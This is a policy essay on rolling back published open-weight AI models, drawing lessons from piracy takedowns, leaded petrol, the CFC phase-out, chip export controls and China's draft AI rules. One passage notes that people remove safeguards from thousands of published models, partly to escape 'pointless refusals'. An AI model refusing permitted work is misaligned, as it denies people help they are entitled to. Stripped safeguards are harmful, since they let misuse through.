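Some people who cause serious harm are probably casual users. A teenager who would make a cruel fake image with the first tool in the search results may not bother to look for a second. A takedown could prevent a lot of this harm, but it would do much less against a criminal group that expects to earn money from an attack and can spend a week finding the weights.

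The value of partial blocking also depends on how much harm each remaining user can do. Film studios lose money roughly in proportion to the number of people who pirate instead of paying, so cutting piracy by a fifth is worthwhile. But if one person with a model could cause a disaster, stopping a fifth of its users would not be enough.

The film studies also suggest why so many model takedowns have achieved little. Deleting WizardLM-2's page, for example, left other users' copies easy to find, much as blocking only The Pirate Bay left other piracy sites available. Removing many copies and the lists that point to them would probably deter more people, although nobody has tested this with models.

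### Where models differ from films

Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that protecting weights will fail, just as attempts to control encryption, copied music and Unix source code did. The comparison is reasonable for small models, which run on an ordinary laptop. It works less well for the largest models, which normally need a server, whereas any home computer could play a pirated song.

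Muffett answers that people already run a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 336 GB. A computer that cheap would have to keep them in slow memory or on a disk, so it would produce text slowly. That may be good enough for someone who needs a few answers, but not for someone who wants to run hundreds of automated attacks at once. Hardware therefore remains an obstacle after a user has found the file, and it limits how much misuse even determined users can carry out if they can't afford a server.

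Models also lose their appeal faster than films do. People still want to watch a good film from 2012, so copyright owners have to keep blocking pirate sites. Most users abandon a model when a better one comes out, so a takedown that holds for a year might cover most of the period in which people would have wanted the model.

But old models keep their capabilities. A model that writes working attacks on unpatched software will remain useful to criminals until the software's owners fix it, even if everyone else has stopped using the model. Many users may also switch to a newer open-weight model with the same dangerous capability, in which case downloads of the old one would fall without reducing the danger.

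## Chokepoints, from leaded petrol to chips and hosting sites

By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, and hundreds of millions of drivers used it. Governments still removed the lead, mostly by regulating a limited number of factories. Regulating a similar chokepoint for AI would be much easier than searching for copies one at a time. A few companies control some stages of AI supply, but most of these stages affect future models more than the ones already in circulation.

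### Removing lead from petrol

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead (TEL) to petrol in 1922 to improve engine performance, according to Ipieca's *The global end of leaded petrol*. Making TEL took a specialised factory because it is so poisonous that workers at the first plants died from handling it. In the 1970s four companies supplied all the TEL sold in America, and roughly 300 refineries turned crude oil into fuel. Regulators could therefore change what more than 100 million vehicles burned without dealing with their drivers.

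From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead damages the converters, so these cars needed unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded petrol fell as people scrapped older cars.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used tradable credits to reduce the lead in the remaining leaded petrol. In 1982 it limited refineries to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and let any refinery that used less sell the difference to another. Suppose two refineries each made 10 million gallons. If the first used 0.8 grams a gallon, it could sell 3 million grams of credits to the second, which could then use 1.4 grams a gallon. Together they would use 22 million grams, the same as if both had met the limit exactly.

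The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refineries that got ahead of schedule in 1985 could save credits to use or sell until the end of 1987. Those with modern equipment cut lead first, which gave older refineries time to catch up. The system depended on the EPA being able to audit every refinery's reports. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

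Many other countries took longer. *The Fuels Campaign*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), counts 117 countries that still used leaded petrol in 2002. That year UNEP and its partners founded the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which went on to support 86 countries. According to the SDG Knowledge Hub, its tasks included technical assistance and investment in refinery upgrades. Refineries needed both because, without lead, they had to improve their petrol in some other way. Ipieca, an oil industry association, was a founding member, so the partnership had some support from producers.

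Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria was the last country to stop, in 2021. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that Algeria's energy ministry announced the decision to stop in June 2021. The ministry expected the national oil company, Sonatrach, to keep selling leaded petrol until the end of the year, but stocks ran out by July. The UNEP partnership could offer advice and money, but only Algeria's government could make Sonatrach stop. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

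### Bribes to keep the last customers

Innospec, a TEL maker previously called Octel, also worked to prolong the additive's use. It bribed Indonesian officials from 2000 to 2005 to buy more TEL, according to a case summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The US Department of Justice reported that the company also paid officials in Iraq to make sure refineries could not switch to a competing product.

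Innospec made about $6.3 million in illicit payments and promised another $2.9 million, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of bribery cases. In return, the company got contracts worth about $177 million, which brought in $60 million in profit. The SEC (2010), the American financial regulator, announced a settlement with US and British authorities of $40.2 million, less than the profit. Two executives pleaded guilty in Britain and a court convicted two others, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*.

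*profits before health* (2010), a post on the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back that is hostile to Octel (later Innospec), claims that the company decided around 2000 to remain the world's only manufacturer of tetraethyl lead (TEL). If this is right, Britain and the United States, where the company had its main offices, could probably have ended leaded petrol years earlier by banning TEL exports, unless another chemical company had started making it. Britain banned leaded petrol at home in 2000, but Innospec went on selling TEL abroad.

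### What makes a good chokepoint

The history of leaded petrol suggests four conditions for an effective chokepoint. There should be few enough actors for a regulator to watch them all. Users should have no easy way around those actors, just as drivers had no easy way around refineries. Violations should be easy to detect, as they are when a laboratory can find lead in a sample from any pump. Some government must also have authority over the actors and be willing to use it. Britain had authority over Innospec's factory but did not use it to stop the exports.

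*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. There are four main candidates.

| Stage of supply | Who controls it | Easiest way around | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A few designers and factories | Chips already sold; smuggling; models small enough for a laptop | Mostly new models, and slowly the machines that run large existing ones |
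| Cloud companies | A few very large companies and many small ones | Buying hardware; renting in another country | Existing copies, while they run on rented machines |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face and a few others | Torrents; other sites | New downloads |
| Developers | The few companies that can train a leading model | Waiting for another developer to publish | Future models |

Payment firms and app stores are chokepoints for commercial services, such as apps that make nude images of real people, but downloading a free file requires neither.

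### AI chips

AI chips meet the first condition best. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* notes that most chips are made in Asia, while American companies have historically dominated the market for chipmaking equipment. That dominance gave the US government authority over factories in other countries, and since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

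Chip controls are much better at preventing the training of a new model than the use of an old one. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that both American and Chinese officials have used in draft or final rules, would take about 32,000 H100s three months. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, can run on as few as eighteen chips with the same amount of memory as an H100, which would fit in three ordinary AI servers. A government has a fair chance of noticing an order for 32,000 chips, but a smuggler or reseller could supply eighteen.

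The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has a similar concern. *China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (longform.social, 2026) quotes its view that American controls mainly restrict chips for training, while open models reduce the computing power needed to deploy AI.

Over several years, chip controls would also affect existing copies of models. Unlike weights, chips break and become obsolete, so a country that couldn't replace them would have fewer machines for running large models. Small models would still run on ordinary computers. Export controls also don't stop someone in the United States from misusing a downloaded model on American hardware.

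### The argument that denial helps rivals

In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and suggest that denying China chips may have sped this up. This is plausible, since companies that can't buy the best chips have a strong reason to train models more efficiently and to support domestic chipmakers.

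But the timing alone doesn't show that the controls narrowed the gap. The gap might have narrowed even faster if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead so far. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that such controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay may still be useful if it gives software companies time to fix the flaws that a stronger open-weight model could exploit.

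The claim that restrictions push customers towards rivals has more direct support. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that after the June suspension of two Anthropic models, the former US official Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. But this was a prediction, made only two weeks after the order.

Export controls can also give developers a reason to publish their models' weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that meaningful enforcement is impractical once weights are published. But as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out, a developer in another country who trained a model on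 American-controlled chips could escape the restrictions by publishing it. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

### Cloud companies

Of the four chokepoints, only cloud companies could quickly stop people from using copies they already have. A company that charges for answers from a particular open-weight model knows what it is running and can stop. A company that rents out bare servers knows who is paying and for how many chips, but it would have to inspect the customer's files to learn which model the servers were running. Customers can encrypt or rename those files, and a rental of eighteen chips would hardly stand out.

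In January 2024 the US government proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. The proposal never took effect. It would have done little about downloaded models, because it would have required reports on training but not on inference.

A rollback rule could name the withdrawn models and forbid companies to sell access to them. This would be fairly easy to check, since a company has to advertise what it offers. Extending the rule to companies that rent out bare servers would require far more intrusive monitoring of legitimate customers. Either way, users could turn to a company in another country, so the rule would work much better if the United States and China both adopted it.

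### Hosting sites

Hosting sites are few and their pages are public, so violations are easy to find. But people can share models through torrents instead, and authority over the sites is divided between countries. An American order to Hugging Face, a US company, would not bind ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

In July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the US Entity List, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Listing them would not help much to roll back capabilities already in circulation, because the list restricts what people may export to a company but doesn't by itself forbid anyone to download the company's models. The US added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, and the company published the weights of GLM-5.2 seventeen months later.

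Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues for an outright ban on models that fail a mandatory safety review, including open-weight ones. It quotes AI writer Tony Peng's objection that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". Peng is probably right that a ban wouldn't stop people who are determined to get a model. But legitimate companies also run models for other people, so stopping those companies would make the largest models harder for casual users to reach.

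The companies at these chokepoints don't want to play this role. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a joint letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies opposed a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed days later. The signatories include the leading chip designer, one of the largest cloud companies and the main hosting site, so a government would probably have to compel them. In the United States, it might also have to defend its rule in court, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

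### China's draft rules for developers

A developer can keep its next model's weights from spreading by not publishing them. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, China's government has more influence over the supply of such models than any other government. So far it has mostly supported open release. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their weights, and that open weights and low prices have sped up global adoption of their models.

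In July 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

The magazine journalist 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that China's draft rules would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 operations of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, falls below the parameter threshold, but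 its capability ranking would put it within the draft's scope if DeepSeek had not already published it.

A restriction here means that the exporter needs a licence. The commerce ministry's explanation, which 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua, treats different kinds of export very differently:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
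|---|---|
| Sells access through an API (a programming interface), website or app | Outside the controls |
| Continues to offer technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on other machines abroad | Ordinary licence, with some exceptions |

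The draft therefore does not restrict existing weights and would still allow new open releases. The ministry said companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they filed.

Public comments closed on November 15, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Since October 16, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered for open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones.

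CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open weights. "Potential" seems right, because registration gives officials advance notice of a release, and a government that issues licences automatically can later start reviewing them. It could then stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, which no American rule can do.

The draft's outright bans could matter sooner. One covers AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Officials presumably mean specialised tools, but several general models can already write working attacks. If officials applied the ban to those models, the automatic licence might not help their developers.

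Even before the draft, experts disagreed about how far Beijing would go. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that observers had predicted a crackdown since January 2025, but open releases had continued. The first registrations fit Webster's observation better, but they give little evidence of what Beijing would do with a model much more dangerous than today's.

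### Tracking chips and gathering them in one place

A large weakness of export controls is that a seller often can't tell where a chip ends up. The most ambitious proposals would fix this by monitoring chips after their sale.

One method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

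maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. The owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem closer they would have to extract its key or relay the message to another chip that held the key.

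The Chip Security Act, a bill that American lawmakers introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. The check is cheap, since it needs only some servers and software on chips that can already sign messages. A bigger drawback than the expense may be that buyers trust American chips less. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If buyers fear that the American government could track their chips or switch them off, they have another reason to buy Chinese ones.

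Location checks also don't reveal what a chip is doing. They could expose a smuggled chip, but a chip in an approved country could still run any downloaded model. Some treaty proposals would therefore gather chips into sites where inspectors could monitor their use. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement of this kind. It would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips to move it to a monitored facility.

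This is the strongest form of chokepoint, because it could in principle make large models hard to run even for people who already have the weights. It would also be extremely demanding, because sixteen H100s cost only roughly half a million dollars in 2025 and the rule would therefore apply to many universities and ordinary companies as well as to AI developers. The United States and China would have to trust each other's inspections and find chips that owners had hidden. Inspectors would gain power over a technology that much of the economy uses, and a government could abuse that power to spy on companies or decide who may use AI.

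The United States and China are still far from such a treaty. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's article on the draft rules.

The institute chose its threshold mainly to prevent the training of more dangerous models, and the threshold would miss many models already in circulation. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold about 2.5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would just exceed this. A trillion-parameter model needs only seven chips, so to cover it, a treaty would have to monitor clusters less than half the size of the threshold.

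## Substitutes and producer support, from CFCs to AI models

Innospec bribed officials to keep buying its lead additive, but DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), eventually supported a worldwide ban on them. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, expanded foam and cleaned circuit boards. They went out of use largely because users found other ways to do these jobs and the biggest producers expected to profit from the change.

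People also replace old AI models, much faster and without any ban. But a substitute removes a dangerous capability from use only if the people who misuse it are willing to switch.

### The science and the 1978 aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere because they react with almost nothing, which also made them safe to use in kitchens.

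DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The company promised to stop production if credible research showed that CFCs posed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it lobbied against regulation and warned of the cost to the economy.

Consumers acted before the government did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nonessential sprays, and production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95%. The switch was cheap because pump sprays and other propellants already existed. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in America while their industry denied at home that alternatives were available, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) point out in *The global search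 and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

The ban removed only the use that was easiest to replace. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost demand. But the ban left American producers with more factories than they needed, which kept CFC prices flat after inflation for over a decade. DuPont therefore had less to lose when regulators took up CFCs again.

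### DuPont's change of position

By the late 1970s DuPont had identified several replacement chemicals, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation.

In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company endorsed international limits. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

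DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that commercial interests mattered too. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the expertise to make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase, since the coolant was a small part of their costs. But customers would not pay so much more while CFCs remained on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

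The commercial explanation also accounts for DuPont's insistence on an international agreement. After the American aerosol ban, European producers had gained market share at DuPont's expense, and the company did not want this to happen again. It also preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. *Du Pont*, a critical history of the company's conduct, accuses it of campaigning against effective controls even after governments had signed the treaty.

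### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its first targets were modest. According to a Clinton White House summary, members had to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, while developing countries that used few CFCs got ten more years. Falkner (2005) calls this a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and gives more weight to what members did next. In 1990 they agreed to end production entirely by 2000. The United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995.

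Trade rules gave countries a reason to join, since those that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop buying those from non-members.

Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching for countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person.

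The treaty text published by UNEP bans CFC production but lets members agree on exemptions for essential uses that are hard to replace, such as asthma inhalers. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, served as temporary substitutes. The treaty then phased them out as well, though it allows a small amount until 2030, mainly to service old cooling equipment. Many users moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but warm the climate, and in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too.

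Treaty members relied on expert panels to tell them how fast they could phase out CFCs. In 1979, a Rand Corporation study had concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a US National Academy of Sciences study had put the limit at 50%. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why the treaty's technology panel did better. Most of its members came from companies that used CFCs and now had to find replacements. The panel at first excluded CFC manufacturers because negotiators did not trust them. Engineers from competing firms solved problems together and repeatedly found that they could make cuts sooner than expected.

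The table's world figures come from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, and its American figures come from Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs*. The table also uses the sum of five types of CFC in the European Commission's *Statistical Factsheet* (2009). The American figures are weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

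| Where | CFC production in 1986 | Later production | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.1 million tons | 43,000 tons in 2005; 63 tons in 2010 | 96% by 2005; over 99.9% by 2010 |
| United States | 311,021 tons | 676 tons in 1996 | 99.8% |
| European Union | 442,567 tonnes | 7,875 tonnes in 2005 | 98% |

American CFC production fell below half of its 1986 level in 1992, six years before the treaty's original deadline. The treaty and a congressional tax on CFCs both contributed to the decline.

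CFC users often chose substitutes other than the ones DuPont had planned to sell. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of CFC uses switched to other fluorinated chemicals. In the rest, people changed to a different technology, stopped the chemicals from escaping, or did without the product. Electronics companies, for example, started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

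### Whether the treaty or the substitutes came first

Historians and economists disagree about whether substitutes led producers to support CFC controls or the prospect of controls led producers to develop substitutes. Sunstein writes that American industry changed its position in 1986 "apparently as a result of significant progress in producing safe substitutes". Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. European officials suspected at the time that American companies had developed substitutes in secret. If the officials were right, governments that want to withdraw a product should wait until a substitute is ready.

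In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) argues that the treaty came before the growth in work on substitutes. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with those on chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Work on the substitutes was low and flat until 1987. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by 400% and articles by 500%. With a comparison group constructed differently, the increases were about 135% and 180%.

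Dugoua found that patenting of CFC substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them immediately. She also found a similar rise for substitutes that never went into consumer products, which suggests that public pressure was not the main cause.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DuPont knew which molecules were promising, but not how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic or how to adapt existing equipment. In March 1988 its officials still said that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Companies had little reason to work on these problems until they expected CFCs to become scarce. Dugoua's comparison is good evidence that regulation sped up the work,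 though it can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the threat of stricter American rules or the new science of 1988.

### Why asbestos survived many national bans

No major asbestos producer supported a phase-out the way DuPont did with CFCs. Asbestos is a mineral fibre that strengthens cement and resists fire, and people who inhale it can develop cancer decades later. World production peaked at nearly 5 million tonnes in 1977. About 70 countries have since banned it, but mines still produce more than a million tonnes a year, mostly in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil.

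Builders can use plastic or cellulose fibres instead of asbestos, but asbestos cement makes cheap roofing, and India and other Asian countries still import the fibre. When rich countries stopped buying, mining companies sold asbestos to poorer ones. DuPont could switch from CFCs to other chemicals, but an asbestos mine can't produce the substitute fibres.

Asbestos producers have also faced much weaker international rules. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, only requires exporters of listed chemicals to get the importing government's informed consent. Chrysotile, the main type of asbestos, is not yet listed, because listing requires consensus and a few countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked it. Canada, once a leading exporter, dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last mines had stopped working.

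The supply of open-weight models looks more like the supply of asbestos than of CFCs. Developers in several countries publish competing models, and if some withdrew theirs, the others would gain users. Most users would find a model easier to replace than either product, though. CFC substitutes cost several times more than CFCs, whereas a new model is usually better and costs less for the same capability.

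### How fast people leave an old model

A developer could draw people away from a dangerous open-weight model by publishing a better one trained on data that excludes the dangerous knowledge. Most users would probably switch without noticing what was missing.

The best data on switching come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which tracks 62 model versions using weekly figures from OpenRouter. All of them were among the most capable tenth of models when they came out. Counting from four weeks after launch, the median version lost half of its share of paid revenue within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty weeks and about 96% within a year. People left because better models had come out, since the versions did not change and their prices rarely did.

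Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next version. This was unusual, since on average about four fifths of the share that a version lost went to newer versions from other companies. So a developer that publishes a safer successor can't assume that its old users will switch to it.

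The successor also has to be good. Zhang and colleagues estimate how strongly buyers respond to capability, measured in standard deviations across models. With price and other features equal:

ratio of two models' shares = e^(2.74 × difference in capability)

A model that was a quarter of a standard deviation weaker than a rival would get about half as much use, because e^(2.74 × −0.25) ≈ 0.5. If leaving out dangerous knowledge made a model even slightly worse at ordinary work, many users would switch to another model.

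A version's use can also hold steady while its share falls, and the amount of use matters more than the share to someone trying to reduce misuse. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version with 4% of its original share would still earn 0.04 × 12 = 48% of its original revenue. Among the leading versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8% less than before.

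How quickly people leave a model also depends on what they use it for. A leading version loses half its share in about nine weeks for programming and about seven months for role-play, but its share for translation does not fall. People may keep using an old model for a long time if it is good enough for their task.

Like OpenRouter's other data, these figures leave out copies that people run on their own machines. Companies that have tested their products with a particular version probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

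### Users who want the dangerous capability

CFC users wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and ozone damage was a side effect, so they were satisfied with anything that met those needs at a reasonable price. Someone who wants a model's help to build a weapon wants the capability that the safer model lacks, so a better general-purpose model is no substitute.

The image generator Stable Diffusion offers rough evidence that people reject a newer model if it lacks something they want. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained and stayed with version 1.5, and Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 two weeks later. Version 1.5 stayed popular even after Runway deleted the original copy in 2024. But version 2.0 was also worse at imitating artists' styles and did not work with many existing add-ons,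 so the filter was only one reason to avoid it.

People have removed the safeguards from thousands of models on Hugging Face, although they could have used the ordinary versions for free. Many of them probably wanted franker fiction or fewer pointless refusals, so this is further evidence of a demand for unrestricted models more than a demand for weapons. It also shows that people who want a forbidden capability don't have to stay with an old model if they can modify a new one. Leaving the relevant knowledge out of the new model would make this harder than training it to refuse.

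The difference between CFCs and AI matters more for some capabilities than for others. Few people need detailed instructions for making a virus more dangerous, so a model without them could satisfy nearly everyone. Hacking is different because defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws, so a model that could not find flaws would serve them as poorly as it would serve criminals.

Even when misusers refuse to switch, a substitute can make it easier to withdraw the old model. Suppose again that 100,000 people use a model and 100 of them cause serious harm with it. If a safer model attracts 95% of the harmless users and none of the harmful ones, 4,995 harmless users and all 100 harmful users remain. Serious misuse has not fallen, but harmful users now make up about 2% of the total instead of 0.1%. A company that runs the model could find them more easily, or withdraw the model and inconvenience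 far fewer customers.

The CFC phase-out worked in a similar way. Substitutes made the ban affordable, and the ban dealt with people who would not have switched voluntarily. Some foam makers still later used illegally produced CFC-11 because it was cheaper, and copying a model's weights is far easier than making CFC-11 in secret.

A replacement model also has to be safe from the start. The Montreal Protocol's members could replace CFCs with HCFCs for a while and then phase those out too, but if a developer publishes a "safer" model that turns out to have a different dangerous capability, nobody can phase out that model either.

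### Who would support a withdrawal

When DuPont supported a ban on CFCs, the company was no longer earning much from them, had something more profitable to sell, and wanted its competitors to face the same limits. AI companies meet some of these conditions.

| Company | Reasons to support withdrawing an open-weight model | Reasons to resist |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Old versions earn little; it can promote a newer one; it avoids blame for misuse | Many customers chose open weights because nobody could take them away; competitors may gain the users |
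| A developer that mainly sells hosted models | It loses a cheap competitor | A government could use the same power against its own models |
| A site that shares weights | It avoids bad publicity and legal trouble | People come for the wide choice, and can move to another site |
| A company that runs models for customers | Dropping an old model frees chips for newer ones | Some customers have built products around that version |
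| A chip maker | Almost none | Open-weight models give more companies a reason to buy chips |

Companies that run models probably have the least to lose. Zhang and colleagues found that in the median week, the ten largest versions brought in 88% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. Dropping a version outside the top ten would usually cost very little, but dropping a popular new model would cost more.

Developers have said much more publicly about whether to publish a model than about what to do afterwards. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it judged to be high risk. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The same month, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for more safety tests, and Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI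 published the model in August.

By 2026 many companies were more worried about government restrictions. The signatories of the joint letter opposed a ban on open weights, and Anthropic objected to the June suspension of its hosted models. None of these companies promised to help withdraw published weights that turned out to be dangerous.

OpenAI's signature on the letter is a little surprising, since a ban would have hurt competitors that offer similar models for free. It may have wanted to keep open the option of publishing more weights, or feared what a government would restrict next. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that regulators ally with companies that would gain from a restriction. With AI, the obvious candidates are companies that sell hosted models, but many people would suspect them of using safety as a pretext to get rid of cheaper rivals, as Europeans suspected DuPont.

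Some of the treaty's other tools could help change these incentives. A fund could pay for poorer countries to use safer hosted models, or for the computers to run safer open ones, so that they would not have to rely on a withdrawn model because it was free. Trade limits would be much weaker than they were for CFCs, because a government can stop refrigerators at a port but cannot easily stop people from downloading a file. It could still forbid companies to buy AI services from a country that refused to cooperate.

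DuPont also changed course under pressure. In 1986 the manager responsible for its CFC policy believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Developers of open-weight models have had much less reason to expect a government to make them withdraw weights they have already published.

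## Legal powers to recall a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The United States has no law written for this purpose, so officials have used export controls and consumer protection law. Copyright owners may also have a claim if a model's weights contain their work.

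| Power | Who can use it | Against whom | What they must show | Copies that other people hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The model's provider | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Reaches them only through the provider |
| US export order | The Commerce Department | The company that receives the order | A risk of certain military or intelligence uses, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Generally exempt once someone has published the weights |
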